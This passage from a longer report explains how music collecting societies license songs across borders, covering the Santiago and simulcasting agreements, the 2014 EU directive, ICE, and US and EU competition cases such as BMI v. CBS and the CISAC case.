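- Societies would have to distribute fees as closely as possible in proportion to actual use.
- They could spend the money on other purposes only with authorisation from the owners or their representatives.
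- Foreign owners would enjoy the same treatment as a society's own members.
- A state could force owners to use a society only for those rights on which Berne already lets it impose conditions.

Societies already promised one another something close to the second and fourth proposals. A foreign society that signed a contract with the 10 percent clause had arguably given the authorisation required by the third. The first and last proposals would have limited governments, and a contract between SACEM and GEMA cannot bind the German parliament. So although WIPO's members left collective licensing out of the treaties, the societies could arrange most of what was proposed themselves, except protection from national laws.

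The societies did need states to give foreign authors enforceable rights. Under Article 3(1), a society enforces those rights within the limits of the protection that local law gives to foreign works. A German court can make a bar pay for playing a French songwriter's music because the Berne Convention obliges Germany to give the songwriter a right, which a contract between two societies can't do. The convention sometimes led directly to changes in national law. Germany's copyright act of 1901 let manufacturers reproduce music on discs and similar devices without permission. After a conference in Berlin revised the convention in 1908, Germany amended the act in 1910 to give composers a right over such reproductions.

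ASCAP and PRS made their agreement in 1919, although the United States did not join the Berne Convention until 1989. The United States and Britain had protected each other's authors since 1891 under a bilateral arrangement. A reciprocal agreement therefore needs a right that foreigners can enforce in the local courts, and Berne was the usual but not the only source of that right.

Governments also took part in the network directly. In 1933 the Nazi government gave a single approved society, STAGMA, a legal monopoly in Germany. The 2002 handbook lists public or semi-public bodies that managed music rights in Algeria, Morocco, Senegal and the Soviet Union, and GEMA's list of contract partners includes the Algerian one, ONDA. The Nordic countries passed laws that filled the remaining gaps in the repertoire through extended licences. The societies privately wrote the rules for dealing with each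 other, while governments provided the rights, the courts and, in some countries, the society itself.

### Where the network works badly

A society is only as useful abroad as its partner there. In 2002, Ficsor reported that several developing countries had no music society, or had one that existed in principle but did not function. Laakkonen and colleagues also noted the missing societies in 2023, and observed that authors in those places can only enforce their rights individually. For most songwriters, that means their rights go unenforced. CISAC has members in 111 countries, which leaves dozens without one.

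Some functioning societies are expensive to run. Ficsor put the normal costs of an established performing rights society at about 20 percent of collections, and those of a new one at 30 percent or more. Equal treatment does not protect against these costs, because the society's own members bear them too. With a 30 percent deduction instead of GEMA's 15, the French songwriter's €4,000 would fall to €2,280 by the time SACEM paid her.

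Changes of government have also disrupted the network. When some formerly communist countries closed their state copyright agencies, several new societies formed and competed, and some fought one another. Foreign societies then had to guess which one to trust with their repertoire. Hungary avoided this by turning its existing agency, ARTISJUS, into a private authors' society and supporting it through the change, though the praise for this approach comes from Ficsor, who used to run the agency.

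The societies find weak copyright law harder to get around than a weak partner, which they can train. CISAC and WIPO run programmes to set up and improve societies in developing countries. But Oron told the centenary assembly that visual artists and audiovisual creators still lack substantive rights in many countries. A society representing them in such a country can sign the model contract with every other CISAC member and still have no rights to license to a local broadcaster.

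## What satellite and internet use did to country-by-country licensing

Collecting societies defended having one licensor per country by pointing to the cost of finding unlicensed bars. That defence is weaker for a radio station streaming from Berlin to Lisbon, because the station is one business at a known address and its servers can log what it played and how many people listened in each country.

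Under the country-of-destination principle, the law still treated the stream as a separate performance in every country where people could receive it, so the Berlin station needed Portuguese rights as well as German ones. GEMA couldn't supply the Portuguese rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 8 October 2002*, no society's existing contracts let it sell one licence covering many repertoires in many countries. Each society offered much the same catalogue, but a service might have to approach 25 of them to cover the EU, according to *Performing Rights Societies and the Digital Environment*, a study that draws on interviews with seven societies in the winter of 2005–06.

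Societies had licensed across borders before. When large record companies concentrated their pressing plants in a few countries, they could get a central licence from the society in the country where they made or distributed the discs. But the societies had to negotiate these arrangements among themselves, and did so for a few big customers.

### Sydney, 1987: one satellite, one licence

Direct broadcasting satellites brought the problem to radio and television in the 1980s. CISAC responded in 1987 by adding the Sydney Agreement to its model contract. The agreement let the society in the country where a programme was sent up to the satellite license it for the whole area where dishes could receive it. Every other society in that area could either accept the licence as valid in its own country or insist on approving it first.

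Within the EU, the Sydney Agreement lasted until a 1993 directive on satellite and cable removed the need for it. The directive provided that a satellite broadcast takes place only in the country where the signal originates, so a broadcaster needed rights for that country alone. The Commission later argued that this had made the agreement obsolete. The agreement also covered countries outside the EU, where the directive did not apply.

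The directive fixed by law the country where a satellite broadcast takes place, and so which country's rights a broadcaster needs. The societies had previously settled this by agreement. A similar law for AI training would tell a developer which country's rights it needs, but it might also lead developers to train in the country with the weakest rights.

### Santiago, 2000: one licence, but only from your own society

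No such definition existed for the internet, so the societies went back to contracts. In September 2000, at CISAC's congress in Santiago de Chile, five of them (BMI of the United States, BUMA of the Netherlands, GEMA, PRS and SACEM) agreed to let one another license online music worldwide. They said in BMI's *Worldwide Internet Licenses To Be Granted by Five Copyright Organizations* (2000) that online users did not want to deal with a separate organisation in each country. The agreements covered webcasting, streaming, music on demand and the music in online video.

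More than forty other societies soon joined. A stream or download also copies the song, which requires a separate permission called the mechanical right. BIEM's members adopted a matching Barcelona Agreement for that right in September 2001. In principle, a service could now clear nearly all the world's songs for the whole internet through its own country's society.

The same rule brought the system down, because it limited each service to its home society. A French webcaster had to buy from SACEM even if BUMA would have charged less for administration. The Commission liked the single licence but objected to the lack of choice. It warned sixteen societies that they might be breaking competition law, according to Agence Europe's *Commission opens proceedings into collective licensing of music copyrights for online use* (2004). A society that can't lose customers has little reason to cut its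 costs. The Commission also saw no technical need to extend the old national monopolies to the internet, which anyone could monitor remotely.

Most of the societies opposed the Commission, but BUMA and Belgium's SABAM undertook in 2005 to stay out of any online agreement with the kind of clause it objected to. The Santiago Agreement had already expired at the end of 2004 without renewal, and according to the General Court, licensing went back to one country at a time. The Commission had wanted online services to be able to choose their society, but for a while they could no longer get a single licence.

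### Simulcasting, 2002: competition on the fee alone

The record companies' societies had already found terms that the Commission would accept. In November 2000 IFPI, the record industry's international federation, notified the Commission of an agreement on simulcasting, which means sending a station's ordinary broadcast over the internet as it airs. The first version had the same flaw as the Santiago agreement, because a station could get a licence only from the society in the country where its signal originated. In June 2001 IFPI amended it so that a station in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could buy a licence from any participating society there. The Commission exempted the agreement from the ban on restrictive agreements in October 2002.

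The agreement also addressed a fear that letting stations choose their society would start a price war over royalties. The society selling the licence had to charge the combined tariffs of all the countries the station reached. Suppose an Irish station streams to Ireland, Sweden and Austria, where the tariffs for its audience come to €300, €200 and €100. It owes the record companies €600 whichever society sells the licence. If the Irish society charges €90 for administration and the Swedish one €60, the station saves €30 by buying from the Swedish society. The societies agreed to state the administration fee separately so that stations could compare fees.

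These figures are invented, and the separation was less complete in practice because each society could still negotiate rebates and discounts. A society could therefore have undercut the others on more than administration. The parties also told the Commission that simulcasting earned little and that societies mostly asked for a lump sum.

The 29 participating societies, eighteen of them European, adopted the scheme as an experiment due to end in December 2004. Record producers made a similar agreement for webcasting in 2003, and in 2008 the Commission was still citing both as evidence that a society need not be present in a country to license there. Both are weak precedents for songs, however. Hoeren's *Collecting societies and cultural diversity in the music sector*, which summarises a study for the European Parliament, reports that major record companies often license their online rights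 themselves. The record producers' societies were competing over a minor part of their business, whereas the songwriters' societies would have been competing over much of their future income.

### 2005: the owners choose

In July 2005 a Commission study concluded that Europe trailed the United States in online music sales mainly because of the societies' territorial licensing. Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner responsible, said Europe's model "belongs more to the nineteenth century than to the 21st". The comparison slightly overstated how easy licensing was in the United States. A service there needed licences from only three societies for performing rights, but mechanical rights were licensed separately. ASCAP, BMI and the Harry Fox Agency, which handles mechanical rights, tried that year to create one licence for both kinds of right and gave up when they could not agree a rate with users.

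GESAC, the European group of authors' societies, opposed legislation and argued that the Santiago and Barcelona agreements had satisfied everyone. Instead of legislating, the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that rights holders should be able to entrust their online rights for the whole EU to a society of their choice.

The simulcasting agreement let users choose among societies that all sold the same catalogue, whereas the recommendation let owners choose among societies, so each society had a different catalogue to sell. Societies would compete hard for a big publisher's songs, but once the publisher had picked one, a streaming service that wanted those songs had to deal with that society.

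Large music publishers were best placed to use the new freedom because they generally held the mechanical rights to British and American songs themselves, whereas continental songwriters had usually assigned theirs to a society. EMI Music Publishing gave its Anglo-American songs to CELAS, a joint venture of GEMA and PRS. The General Court dates CELAS to January 2006, and Hoeren dates the company itself to 2007. In July 2008 GEMA set up a subsidiary, PAECOL, to license the mechanical rights of another large publisher, Sony/ATV. Spain's SGAE collected mandates for Latin American music from publishers and from societies across the Atlantic.

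By the end of January 2009 CELAS had licensed more than 20 of Europe's largest digital services. It represented about half a million works, but roughly 40 percent of them had other owners too, so a CELAS licence alone was not enough to use them. If an EMI writer and a Sony/ATV writer had written a song together, a service needed one writer's mechanical rights from CELAS and the other's from PAECOL. Neither licensed performing rights, so the service had to get those elsewhere. Before the publishers moved their mechanical rights to CELAS and PAECOL, a service operating only in Germany could have licensed all these rights from GEMA.

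It is hard to say how much the publishers gained, because CELAS and PAECOL would not tell the study's researchers what they charged services, what they deducted or how much they paid out. EMI had lifted CELAS's exclusivity, but in May 2009 CELAS still stated on its website that only it and its approved agents could license the rights. CELAS also told the Commission that competition to license the same songs could push down the value of music, so it evidently did not want the kind of competition the simulcasting agreement had allowed.

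Societies in the neighbouring Nordic and Baltic countries pooled their repertoires instead of licensing them separately, and offered one licence covering both kinds of right in eight countries. The big publishers, by contrast, could do well by licensing their catalogues separately.

### The 2014 directive

The EU turned the 2005 recommendation's approach into law in Directive 2014/26/EU. *The Empire Strikes Back* (Quintais, 2013) traces the draft directive's "European Licensing Passport" to that recommendation. The Court had just annulled part of the Commission's 2008 antitrust decision against the societies, and Quintais thought this weakened the case for the passport, but legislators went ahead with it.

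The passport sets conditions for any society that licenses online music in several countries. The society must be able to process large amounts of data, identify accurately which songs a service used, send invoices quickly and pay owners on time. The directive does not require a society to offer such licences. A society that does not offer them may ask another to license its repertoire, and the other must accept if it already does this for other societies. This gives songs from small countries a way into the market even if no hub would have sought them out. If a society neither offers these licences nor finds a partner, its members can withdraw their online rights for multi-country licensing and still leave the society to license their music at home.

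Member states had until April 2016 to put the directive into national law. Five met the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 23.

### ICE and the return of pooling

Societies then began to put catalogues back together. GEMA, PRS and Sweden's STIM had shared a copyright database since 2010. After receiving competition clearance in June 2015, they expanded it into a licensing and processing hub called ICE, which has offered their online repertoire across Europe since 2016.

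Other societies and publishers have joined the licensing hub ICE. The video app Triller's licence covered the songs of PRS, GEMA, STIM and Ireland's IMRO, plus the catalogues of three publishing groups, in more than 160 territories (Legrand, *Triller praises ‘smooth process’ leading to deal with European licensing hub ICE*, 2020). BMI added part of its repertoire for Europe in 2020. Austria's AKM joined in 2022 (Creative Industries News, *AKM joins digital licensing hub ICE Core*, 2022), and the Finnish, Norwegian and Icelandic societies began a phased move to the hub's core licence in January 2026.

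IMRO's *ICE passes €1bn a year in royalties distributed* reports that ICE represents over 330,000 rights holders and has paid out more than €4.5 billion since March 2016. ICE took nearly three and a half years to pay out its first €1 billion, and in May 2024 it reported paying out more than that in twelve months. GEMA's *ICE GetOn* describes a database of over 55 million works from seven societies that cover two-thirds of the European market. ICE's core licence does not cover every work in the database.

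IMRO's list of the societies in ICE's core licence leaves out France's SACEM, Italy's SIAE and Spain's SGAE, so a service that wants French, Italian or Spanish songs usually has to license them elsewhere. ICE's licence covers far more countries than GEMA's licence for a German bar, but far fewer songs.

### How well it has worked

The European Commission reviewed the directive in its *Report on the application of Directive 2014/26/EU on collective management of copyright* (2021). It relied largely on *Study on Emerging Issues on Collective Licensing Practices in the Digital Environment* (Bulayenko, van Gompel and colleagues, 2021), which combined reports from national experts with surveys of societies and interviews with regulators. The Commission concluded that services could now license virtually every European society's repertoire for several countries, either from that society or from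 another acting for it. Owners reported better service, though the fees they paid had not fallen.

The same review found that the market remained "to some extent complex and fragmented" because new kinds of licensing body had appeared, some owners had withdrawn their rights from societies, and some repertoires were still available one country at a time. Music services' overall costs seemed to have risen. The Commission found no evidence that this had reduced the variety of music on offer or the share of small European repertoires.

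Owners rarely used the right to withdraw, and those who did were mostly publishers. Smaller owners often knew little about it. Even a few big companies can reshape the market by withdrawing, because they take so many songs with them. The Commission accepted that withdrawals by big owners could have drawbacks.

Supervision of these licences looks thin. Three of the nineteen national authorities that had a procedure for settling disputes over them said that anyone had used it. The music services and licensing bodies that the researchers consulted saw ample room to improve the procedures, which suggests that the low use was not due to a lack of disputes.

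In December 2025, Germany's justice ministry asked interested parties to comment on a planned evaluation of the German law that implements the directive. VG WORT's *Stellungnahme zur Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026) says the law has worked well overall. However, VG WORT licenses texts, so its experience is of little use for judging how music is licensed across borders.

The technology industry's response is much harsher. In *Evaluierung des Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetzes* (2026), the trade association Bitkom argues that the rules on cross-border licensing failed to produce the competition they were meant to create. German law normally obliges a society to license anyone on reasonable terms, but not for online music licences covering several countries. Bitkom says this exemption hurts start-ups and lets large European monopolies set prices. It adds that societies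 seldom disclose how they calculate their cross-border rates, and that it is unclear which court or authority can review them. Bitkom's members pay these fees and want them lower, but the Commission's review, which had no such interest, supports the complaint about costs.

### Better service or a broken licence?

Defenders of the reforms can point to owners who are happier with the service, and to a hub that processes trillions of plays. Critics say the reforms broke up the one thing that made societies useful to music services. Quintais reports that scholars at the Max Planck Institute for competition law thought the old contracts had met the needs of owners and users well. They thought the passport handled scattered rights and legal uncertainty less well, and they leaned towards a single central licensing portal.

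Both sides are partly right, because they are describing different customers. The table shows, in simplified form, what a service has needed to clear a nearly complete catalogue of songs.

| Arrangement | Service in one country | Service across the EU |
|---|---|---|
| National mandates | Usually one licence | One for each country, about 25 in 2006 |
| Santiago and Barcelona, until the end of 2004 | One or two | One or two |
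| Owners choose their licensor | Several | Several |

A Europe-wide streaming company probably has fewer contracts to sign now than it would have had under national mandates, but a German start-up with only German listeners has more. The critics are therefore right that the reforms made licensing harder for small national services, but the single licence they describe mostly covered one country. A single licence for the whole internet was available for about four years, when online music earned little.

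The claim about competition is sound for owners but much weaker for services. A streaming company that dislikes SACEM's price can't replace SACEM's songs with ICE's, because its customers expect both. As with the American societies, a new licensor tends to add another licence to pay for. The simulcasting agreement addressed this by letting several societies sell the same complete catalogue, but the songwriters' societies never adopted that arrangement for the whole of Europe.

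As more societies join ICE, services receive fewer bills and the market moves closer to the central portal that the Max Planck scholars preferred, but services also have fewer sellers to turn to if the price is too high.

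## Competition law against collecting societies and their agreements

Competition law normally forbids competitors to agree on prices, which is what songwriters do when they let one body charge a single price for all their songs. Courts have nevertheless allowed this arrangement, known as a blanket licence, on conditions that they and regulators have worked out since 1941.

### When a pooled price helps users

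A pooled price can be higher or lower than separate prices, depending on whether a user needs every owner's songs or could make do with some of them.

A café that wants quiet jazz could use either of two catalogues. If the owners sold separately, each could undercut the other to win the café's business, and the fee would fall towards the cost of selling a licence. If both sold through one society, the café would lose that choice, and the society would set its price as a cartel does.

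A bar where bands take requests needs a licence for every song, and buying from separate societies can cost it more than buying from one. Suppose 1,000 bars would buy a full licence if it were almost free, and one fewer buys for each euro added to the fee. A single society with no costs earns most by charging €500. Half the bars buy, and it collects €250,000. If two societies split the songs and every bar needs both licences, each society sets its fee without counting the sales the other loses, and they end up charging €333 each. Only 333 bars then buy, paying €667 each, and the societies collect about €222,000 in total. With four societies, the bill rises to €800 and total income falls to €160,000. The French economist Cournot worked out this result in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers need together.

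Most disputes between users and societies depend on which of these descriptions fits the user. A television producer can choose the music for each scene in advance and shop around, but the owner of a bar with live bands can't. The same question would arise for AI developers, who might need a whole repertoire or only enough good text from any source.

### The American decrees

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* recounts how the government used it against ASCAP in February 1941, when ASCAP's songs made up roughly 98 percent of music performances. The government charged that members had agreed to license only through ASCAP, that ASCAP sold only blanket licences, and that it refused licences to users who protested about the fees. It also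 accused the big publishers of running the society for their own benefit. ASCAP settled the civil case within weeks, and its president and entire board pleaded no contest to matching criminal charges. BMI, which broadcasters had founded in 1939 as a rival, also settled that year.

Each settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial. The 1941 decree barred ASCAP from taking exclusive rights, so a songwriter could still sell a licence directly to a radio station. ASCAP also had to treat similar users alike and offer radio stations a licence priced by how much of its music they played.

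A court gained the power to set ASCAP's fees in 1950, after cinema owners had won a case against the society. A film producer already had to negotiate with a song's owner for the right to put the song on the soundtrack, and could buy the right to perform it in cinemas at the same time. The judge therefore saw no saving that could justify a pooled licence for cinemas, and barred ASCAP from selling one. The government and ASCAP wrote the ban into the amended decree of 1950, which also created the fee-setting court, known in the industry as the rate court.

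ASCAP's current rules are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Second Amended Final Judgment* of 2001. ASCAP must license its whole repertoire to anyone who asks in writing, except a user who owes it undisputed fees. If they can't agree on a price within 60 days, the user can ask the court to set one. ASCAP must prove that its fee is reasonable, and if it fails, the judge sets another. The user can play the music in the meantime, paying at most an interim fee that is normally based on the last licence. ASCAP therefore can't threaten to withdraw its songs during a dispute, which is normally a seller's strongest bargaining tool.

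BMI's decree did not provide for a rate court until 1994. Large users benefit most from these courts, since a case costs far more than a café's licence. But once the court has set a fee, ASCAP must offer a comparable fee to similar users who ask for it.

The decree is also meant to preserve competition between songs. The memorandum gives the example of a broadcaster that makes ten programmes, eight of them with ASCAP music, and would pay $80,000 for a blanket licence. A licence priced by programme should cost it $10,000 for each of the eight. If an unknown composer supplies the music for one of those eight for $6,000 instead, the broadcaster saves $4,000. Under a blanket licence, it would pay the composer in addition to the full $80,000.

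This part of the decree worked badly for decades. ASCAP asked for much higher rates for the programme licence than for the blanket one, and demanded burdensome reports from users who chose the programme licence. In 1994 a judge concluded that ASCAP wanted to keep the option "technically available but practically illusory". The 2001 decree therefore states that a typical user that has not replaced any ASCAP music must pay about the same under either licence.

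### CBS and the charge of price-fixing

Under the per se rule, American courts treat some agreements, such as ordinary price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

The television network CBS sued ASCAP and BMI, arguing that a blanket licence was price-fixing and therefore illegal per se. An appeals court agreed. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one.

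Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, accepted that ASCAP literally fixed a price, but noted that two partners in a firm do too. The per se rule is meant for agreements that almost always reduce competition and output. ASCAP combined selling, monitoring and enforcement, which thousands of owners could not afford to do separately, and someone had to set a price for a licence covering millions of songs.

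White also argued that a blanket licence is, to some extent, a different product from the songs in it, because it gives the user immediate access to the whole repertoire without negotiation, which no individual songwriter could sell. On this view ASCAP is a seller in its own right, with songs as its raw material, rather than a sales office where competitors agree on prices. CBS had wanted ASCAP to sell songs at standard rates per use. The Court noted that this might look more like price-fixing than the blanket licence did, because competitors would be agreeing on prices for things they could sell separately.

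The majority also relied on the decrees, which left songwriters free to deal directly with CBS. The trial court had found nothing to prevent such deals. CBS had taken blanket licences since the 1940s and had never tried to license songs any other way before it sued.

The Court left open whether the licence would survive the rule of reason, and conceded that a television network needs it less than a nightclub does. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, agreed that the per se rule didn't apply but thought the licence failed the rule of reason, because a network that has already paid for every song gains nothing by buying one directly, so composers have no way to compete on price. In 1980 the appeals court nevertheless ruled for ASCAP and BMI, because CBS could have bought its licences directly.

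Stevens had the stronger economic argument. A network can be free to buy songs elsewhere and still have no reason to do so, so the decree's programme licence mattered and ASCAP's resistance to it was a serious problem. But his objection applies mainly to users that choose their music in advance, which means it gives little reason to forbid blanket licences for bars.

### The 1947 case against the international network

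The American government also challenged the contracts between societies. In June 1947 it sued ASCAP again, alleging that ASCAP had joined an international organisation of societies and signed exclusive agreements with its foreign members. A foreign society that had given ASCAP its American rights exclusively couldn't also give them to BMI, a competitor founded eight years earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this cut BMI off from relationships it needed to compete in the United States.

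ASCAP settled this case in 1950 too. The resulting "Foreign Decree" barred it from signing exclusive reciprocal agreements and from taking exclusive rights over performances of its members' music abroad. In 1997 the court removed some other limits on ASCAP's dealings with foreign societies but kept these two prohibitions, which the 2001 decree then incorporated. Most of that decree's other rules apply only in the United States, so a French bar can't challenge the price of ASCAP's songs in the New York court.

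CISAC kept an exclusivity clause in its model contract until 1996, 46 years after the Foreign Decree. ASCAP kept exchanging repertoires with foreign societies throughout. The international network evidently did not need exclusive mandates to function, at least with an American partner whose songs were in wide demand.

### European law on tariffs and members

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition and, separately, the abuse of a dominant position. A monopoly is not in itself an abuse, so European authorities have mostly accepted national collecting societies and policed their conduct.

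In 1971 the European Commission ruled that GEMA had abused its position by denying full membership to people from other member states, requiring members to assign it more rights than it needed, and treating importers of records and recording equipment less favourably than German manufacturers. After the ruling, members had more freedom to divide their rights between societies, but CISAC's model contract still restricted societies from accepting one another's nationals until 2004.

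French discothèque owners objected to paying SACEM for music they didn't play. They had tried to license British and American music directly from foreign societies, which refused and sent them back to SACEM. Their disputes led to *Tournier* and *Lucazeau*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1989. The court held that SACEM could insist on licensing its whole repertoire unless a partial licence would protect authors just as well without raising the costs of contracts and inspection. It also held that fees appreciably higher than those in other member states, compared on a consistent basis, were a sign of abuse. The society then had to justify the difference with relevant differences between the countries.

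*OSA* (2014) concerned a Czech spa with radios and televisions in its bedrooms. Czech law gave the society OSA a monopoly, and the spa argued that OSA charged far more than societies in neighbouring countries. The Court of Justice accepted the monopoly because it saw no other way to protect authors as effectively, but added that OSA could still break competition law by charging too much.

In *AKKA/LAA* (2017), the same court explained how to make the comparison. Latvia's competition authority had fined the country's collecting society over the fees it charged shops, after comparing them with fees in Estonia, Lithuania and other member states. The court held that authorities may compare a selected group of countries if they choose the countries by objective criteria, and that they must adjust for differences in purchasing power.

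Suppose a shop pays €120 a year in Latvia and an identical shop pays €150 in France. If overall prices are 30 percent below the EU average in Latvia and 10 percent above it in France, the fees adjusted for price levels are €171 and €136, so the Latvian shop pays more in real terms. The court set no minimum gap, but the difference had to be significant and persistent.

Comparing collecting societies' fees can identify a society whose fees are out of line with the others'. It can't show whether all the societies charge too much, because nearly every fee in the comparison comes from another monopoly. An American rate court can in principle consider what the fees would be in a competitive market, though it too has trouble finding such a market.

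### The CISAC case

Complaints from two broadcasters led to the largest European case. In 2000 the RTL group complained that a CISAC member had refused it a single licence for the whole European Community. In 2003 Music Choice, which ran internet radio and television services, complained about CISAC's model contract. The European Commission sent formal charges in January 2006. CISAC and 18 societies offered to change their practices, but the Commission judged the offer inadequate after consulting market participants.

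In July 2008 the European Commission ruled against 24 European societies, without fining them. The decision covered only internet, satellite and cable use. The Commission objected to the model contract's membership and exclusivity clauses, and to a concerted practice (coordination without a formal agreement) by which the societies had kept each mandate within national borders.

The clauses were easy to prove because they were written in the contracts, but the concerted practice was harder to prove. According to the General Court, the Commission accepted that a society could have good reasons to limit a particular partner to the partner's own country, but objected that essentially all the agreements contained the same limit. There could be up to 276 agreements among 24 societies, and the Commission thought only coordination could explain such uniformity.

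The European Commission ordered each pair of societies to review the territories in their agreement within 120 days. Six weeks after the decision, CISAC's board voted unanimously to leave the territorial provisions of its model contract unchanged. CISAC and most of the societies challenged the decision in court.

#### Why matching limits did not prove collusion

In competition cases, if the Commission has documents showing that firms coordinated, the court requires the firms to dispute those documents. If the Commission has evidence of parallel conduct alone, the firms need only offer another plausible explanation, which the Commission must then discredit. The court resolves any remaining doubt in the firms' favour.

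Lacking emails or minutes, the Commission argued that the societies' history amounted to documentary proof. The court rejected each part of this argument:

- **Meetings at CISAC.** The Commission itself accepted that societies had to cooperate, and could not show that these meetings had dealt with the territorial limits.
- **The Santiago Agreement.** It had let societies sell worldwide internet licences to users in their own countries, which is a different restriction. When it expired, the old limits applied again without anyone having to agree on them.
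- **The Sydney Agreement.** It had let one society license a satellite broadcast for many countries, which is close to the opposite of a national limit.
- **The old exclusivity clause.** Once it was gone, a society could sell its own songs directly to users abroad, so the limits that remained did not have the same effect.

That left the parallel conduct, which the societies explained by the cost of finding unlicensed users. If SACEM appointed GEMA to license French songs in Portugal, GEMA might still need the Portuguese society's help against infringers, so three societies would have costs to cover instead of two. SACEM could choose the Portuguese society for such reasons alone, and PRS and the others could choose it for the same reasons. All the agreements would then look alike without any coordination.

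The Commission replied that online music can be monitored from anywhere because songs carry electronic identifiers and computers have internet addresses. The court answered that these help with services that already have a licence and report what they play, but that the Commission had not explained who would look for the rest or pay for the search.

The Commission's examples of cross-border licensing also gave its case little support. The simulcasting agreement concerned record producers' rights and CELAS licensed mechanical rights, and the Commission had not explained why monitoring performing rights would be similar. Its account of which rights the Nordic and Baltic scheme covered contradicted its own decision. The Commission also supplied no economic analysis of what the societies stood to gain by dropping the limits.

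#### What survived

According to the court's press release, *The General Court partially annuls the Commission decision finding anti-competitive conduct* (2013), the court annulled the finding of a concerted practice for CISAC and 20 societies because it had not been proved, but upheld the rulings against the membership and exclusivity clauses. The concerted practice finding still stood against four other societies because Sweden's STIM had raised the lack of proof too late, Spain's SGAE had filed its case late, and the Belgian and Dutch societies had not sued.

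CISAC treated the judgment as a vindication, saying that there had been no conspiracy and that the contested clauses had already been removed (Standeford, 2013, *EU General Court Clears Copyright Collecting Societies Of Antitrust Charges*). The judgment supports the narrower conclusion that the Commission hadn't proved its case. Habit may explain more of the societies' conduct than either side allowed. The court noted that the online system had grown out of the offline one, and that firms need not start competing the moment a new technology appears.

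Music users were divided as well. The European Broadcasting Union, whose members are among the largest users of music, joined the case on CISAC's side. It valued being able to get the world's music from one national society. But RTL broadcast in several countries and had to deal with several societies.

The court did not rule on whether competition would drive royalties down, as the societies feared. The Commission had suggested that a society could set a wholesale price for its songs and let the others compete only on the margin they added. SACEM would then receive the same amount whether GEMA or PRS sold the licence. This approach resembles the simulcasting agreement and remains the most promising way to keep competition from lowering royalties.

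### The conditions for lawful pooling

American and European authorities have imposed similar conditions by different routes.

| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Owners have an alternative to the society | ASCAP may take only non-exclusive rights | Owners can move some or all of their rights, though many societies take exclusive rights in the meantime |
| Users can get a licence on fair terms | ASCAP must license anyone who asks and treat similar users alike | The 2014 directive requires objective and non-discriminatory terms, with looser rules for new online services |
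| Someone outside the society can correct the price | A federal judge sets disputed fees, and ASCAP bears the burden of proof | Courts and competition authorities can compare fees across countries |
| The pool covers only what needs pooling | ASCAP may not license cinemas | A society must sell partial licences if they would protect authors as well at no greater cost |
| Societies do not tie one another exclusively | The 1950 decree barred ASCAP from exclusive agreements with foreign societies | The General Court upheld the 2008 ruling against exclusivity clauses |

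No court has held that a society must satisfy every condition, and the American conditions bind only ASCAP and BMI. A society with a small repertoire poses less danger to competition, because users can do without it. The conditions matter most when users can't avoid the society, which is also when its blanket licence is most useful.

### Do the decrees protect users or underpay songwriters?

ASCAP and BMI have tried repeatedly to loosen their decrees. In 2014, the Justice Department began a review at their request. Their main proposal would have let publishers withdraw their rights for digital services such as Pandora, an internet radio company, while the societies continued to license bars and broadcasters. European publishers had been free to do much the same since 2005. But a US appeals court ruled in 2015 that ASCAP had to license its entire repertoire to every eligible user, so a publisher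 could not withdraw only its streaming rights.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Department of Justice* (2016) ended the review without changing the decrees. The department alarmed songwriters, however, by interpreting the decrees to require "full-work" licences from each society, so that a user with a licence from either ASCAP or BMI could play a song co-written by members of both. The societies defended "fractional" licences, which cover only their own members' shares.

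Full-work licences would have made the societies compete to license shared songs, avoiding the stacked fees in the example of the 1,000 bars. But some writers would have had to collect royalties through a society they hadn't chosen, or rewrite agreements with their co-writers. A federal judge rejected the department's reading of BMI's decree in September 2016, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2017.

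The department opened another review in 2019. ASCAP proposed replacing both decrees with a lighter one that would expire, noting that the department's own policy was to end such decrees within ten years. The review closed in January 2021 without action. MusicRow's *Music Industry Responds To DOJ Consent Decree Review Ending Without Action* (2021) printed an open letter in which the heads of ASCAP and BMI expressed disappointment. The broadcasters' association, NAB, welcomed the outcome and said the department had found too little consensus to act.

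In February 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office opened an inquiry into the growing number of American collecting societies. *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations*, the Office's summary page, notes that more than 4,865 of the 5,000-odd comments were nearly identical, so the number of comments is weak evidence on the merits. The Office's November 2025 letter to Congress made no new recommendations, antitrust law was mostly outside its scope, and the decrees did not change.

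In the comments, both sides cited the newer societies outside the decrees, such as SESAC and Global Music Rights, when arguing over whether high prices reflect market power or fair value. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that radio stations and film studios accused these societies of extracting disproportionate royalties for small repertoires, whereas ASCAP regards their prices as market value.

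Pandora's disputes with the collecting societies ASCAP and BMI show how hard it is to judge what weight to give direct deals with publishers when setting a society's rate. While some publishers believed they had withdrawn their digital rights from ASCAP, Pandora agreed to a deal with Universal's publishing arm that implied a rate of about 3.4 percent of revenue for ASCAP's share of the music. In 2014 Judge Denise Cote set ASCAP's rate at 1.85 percent. She gave the Universal deal little weight, partly because she found that the publishers and ASCAP had coordinated. A year later, another federal judge gave direct deals more weight and set BMI's rate at 2.5 percent, although the two repertoires are similarly important to users.

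Songwriters also objected to a copyright rule that barred rate courts from considering what a service paid record companies for the same tracks, which was usually far more than it paid songwriters. Congress removed that rule in 2018, so ASCAP and BMI can now cite those payments when they ask for higher rates.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the 2016 decision because it thought looser decrees would let publishers exploit their dominance. There is a strong case for keeping some form of decree to protect bars and broadcasters, which need songs from both societies and would have little defence against a refusal to license. The case for the present level of royalties is weaker, because a rate court is supposed to estimate the competitive price, but the sellers large enough to serve as a benchmark either work under a decree or control songs that users can't do without.

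## Who controls a collecting society, and how control is abused

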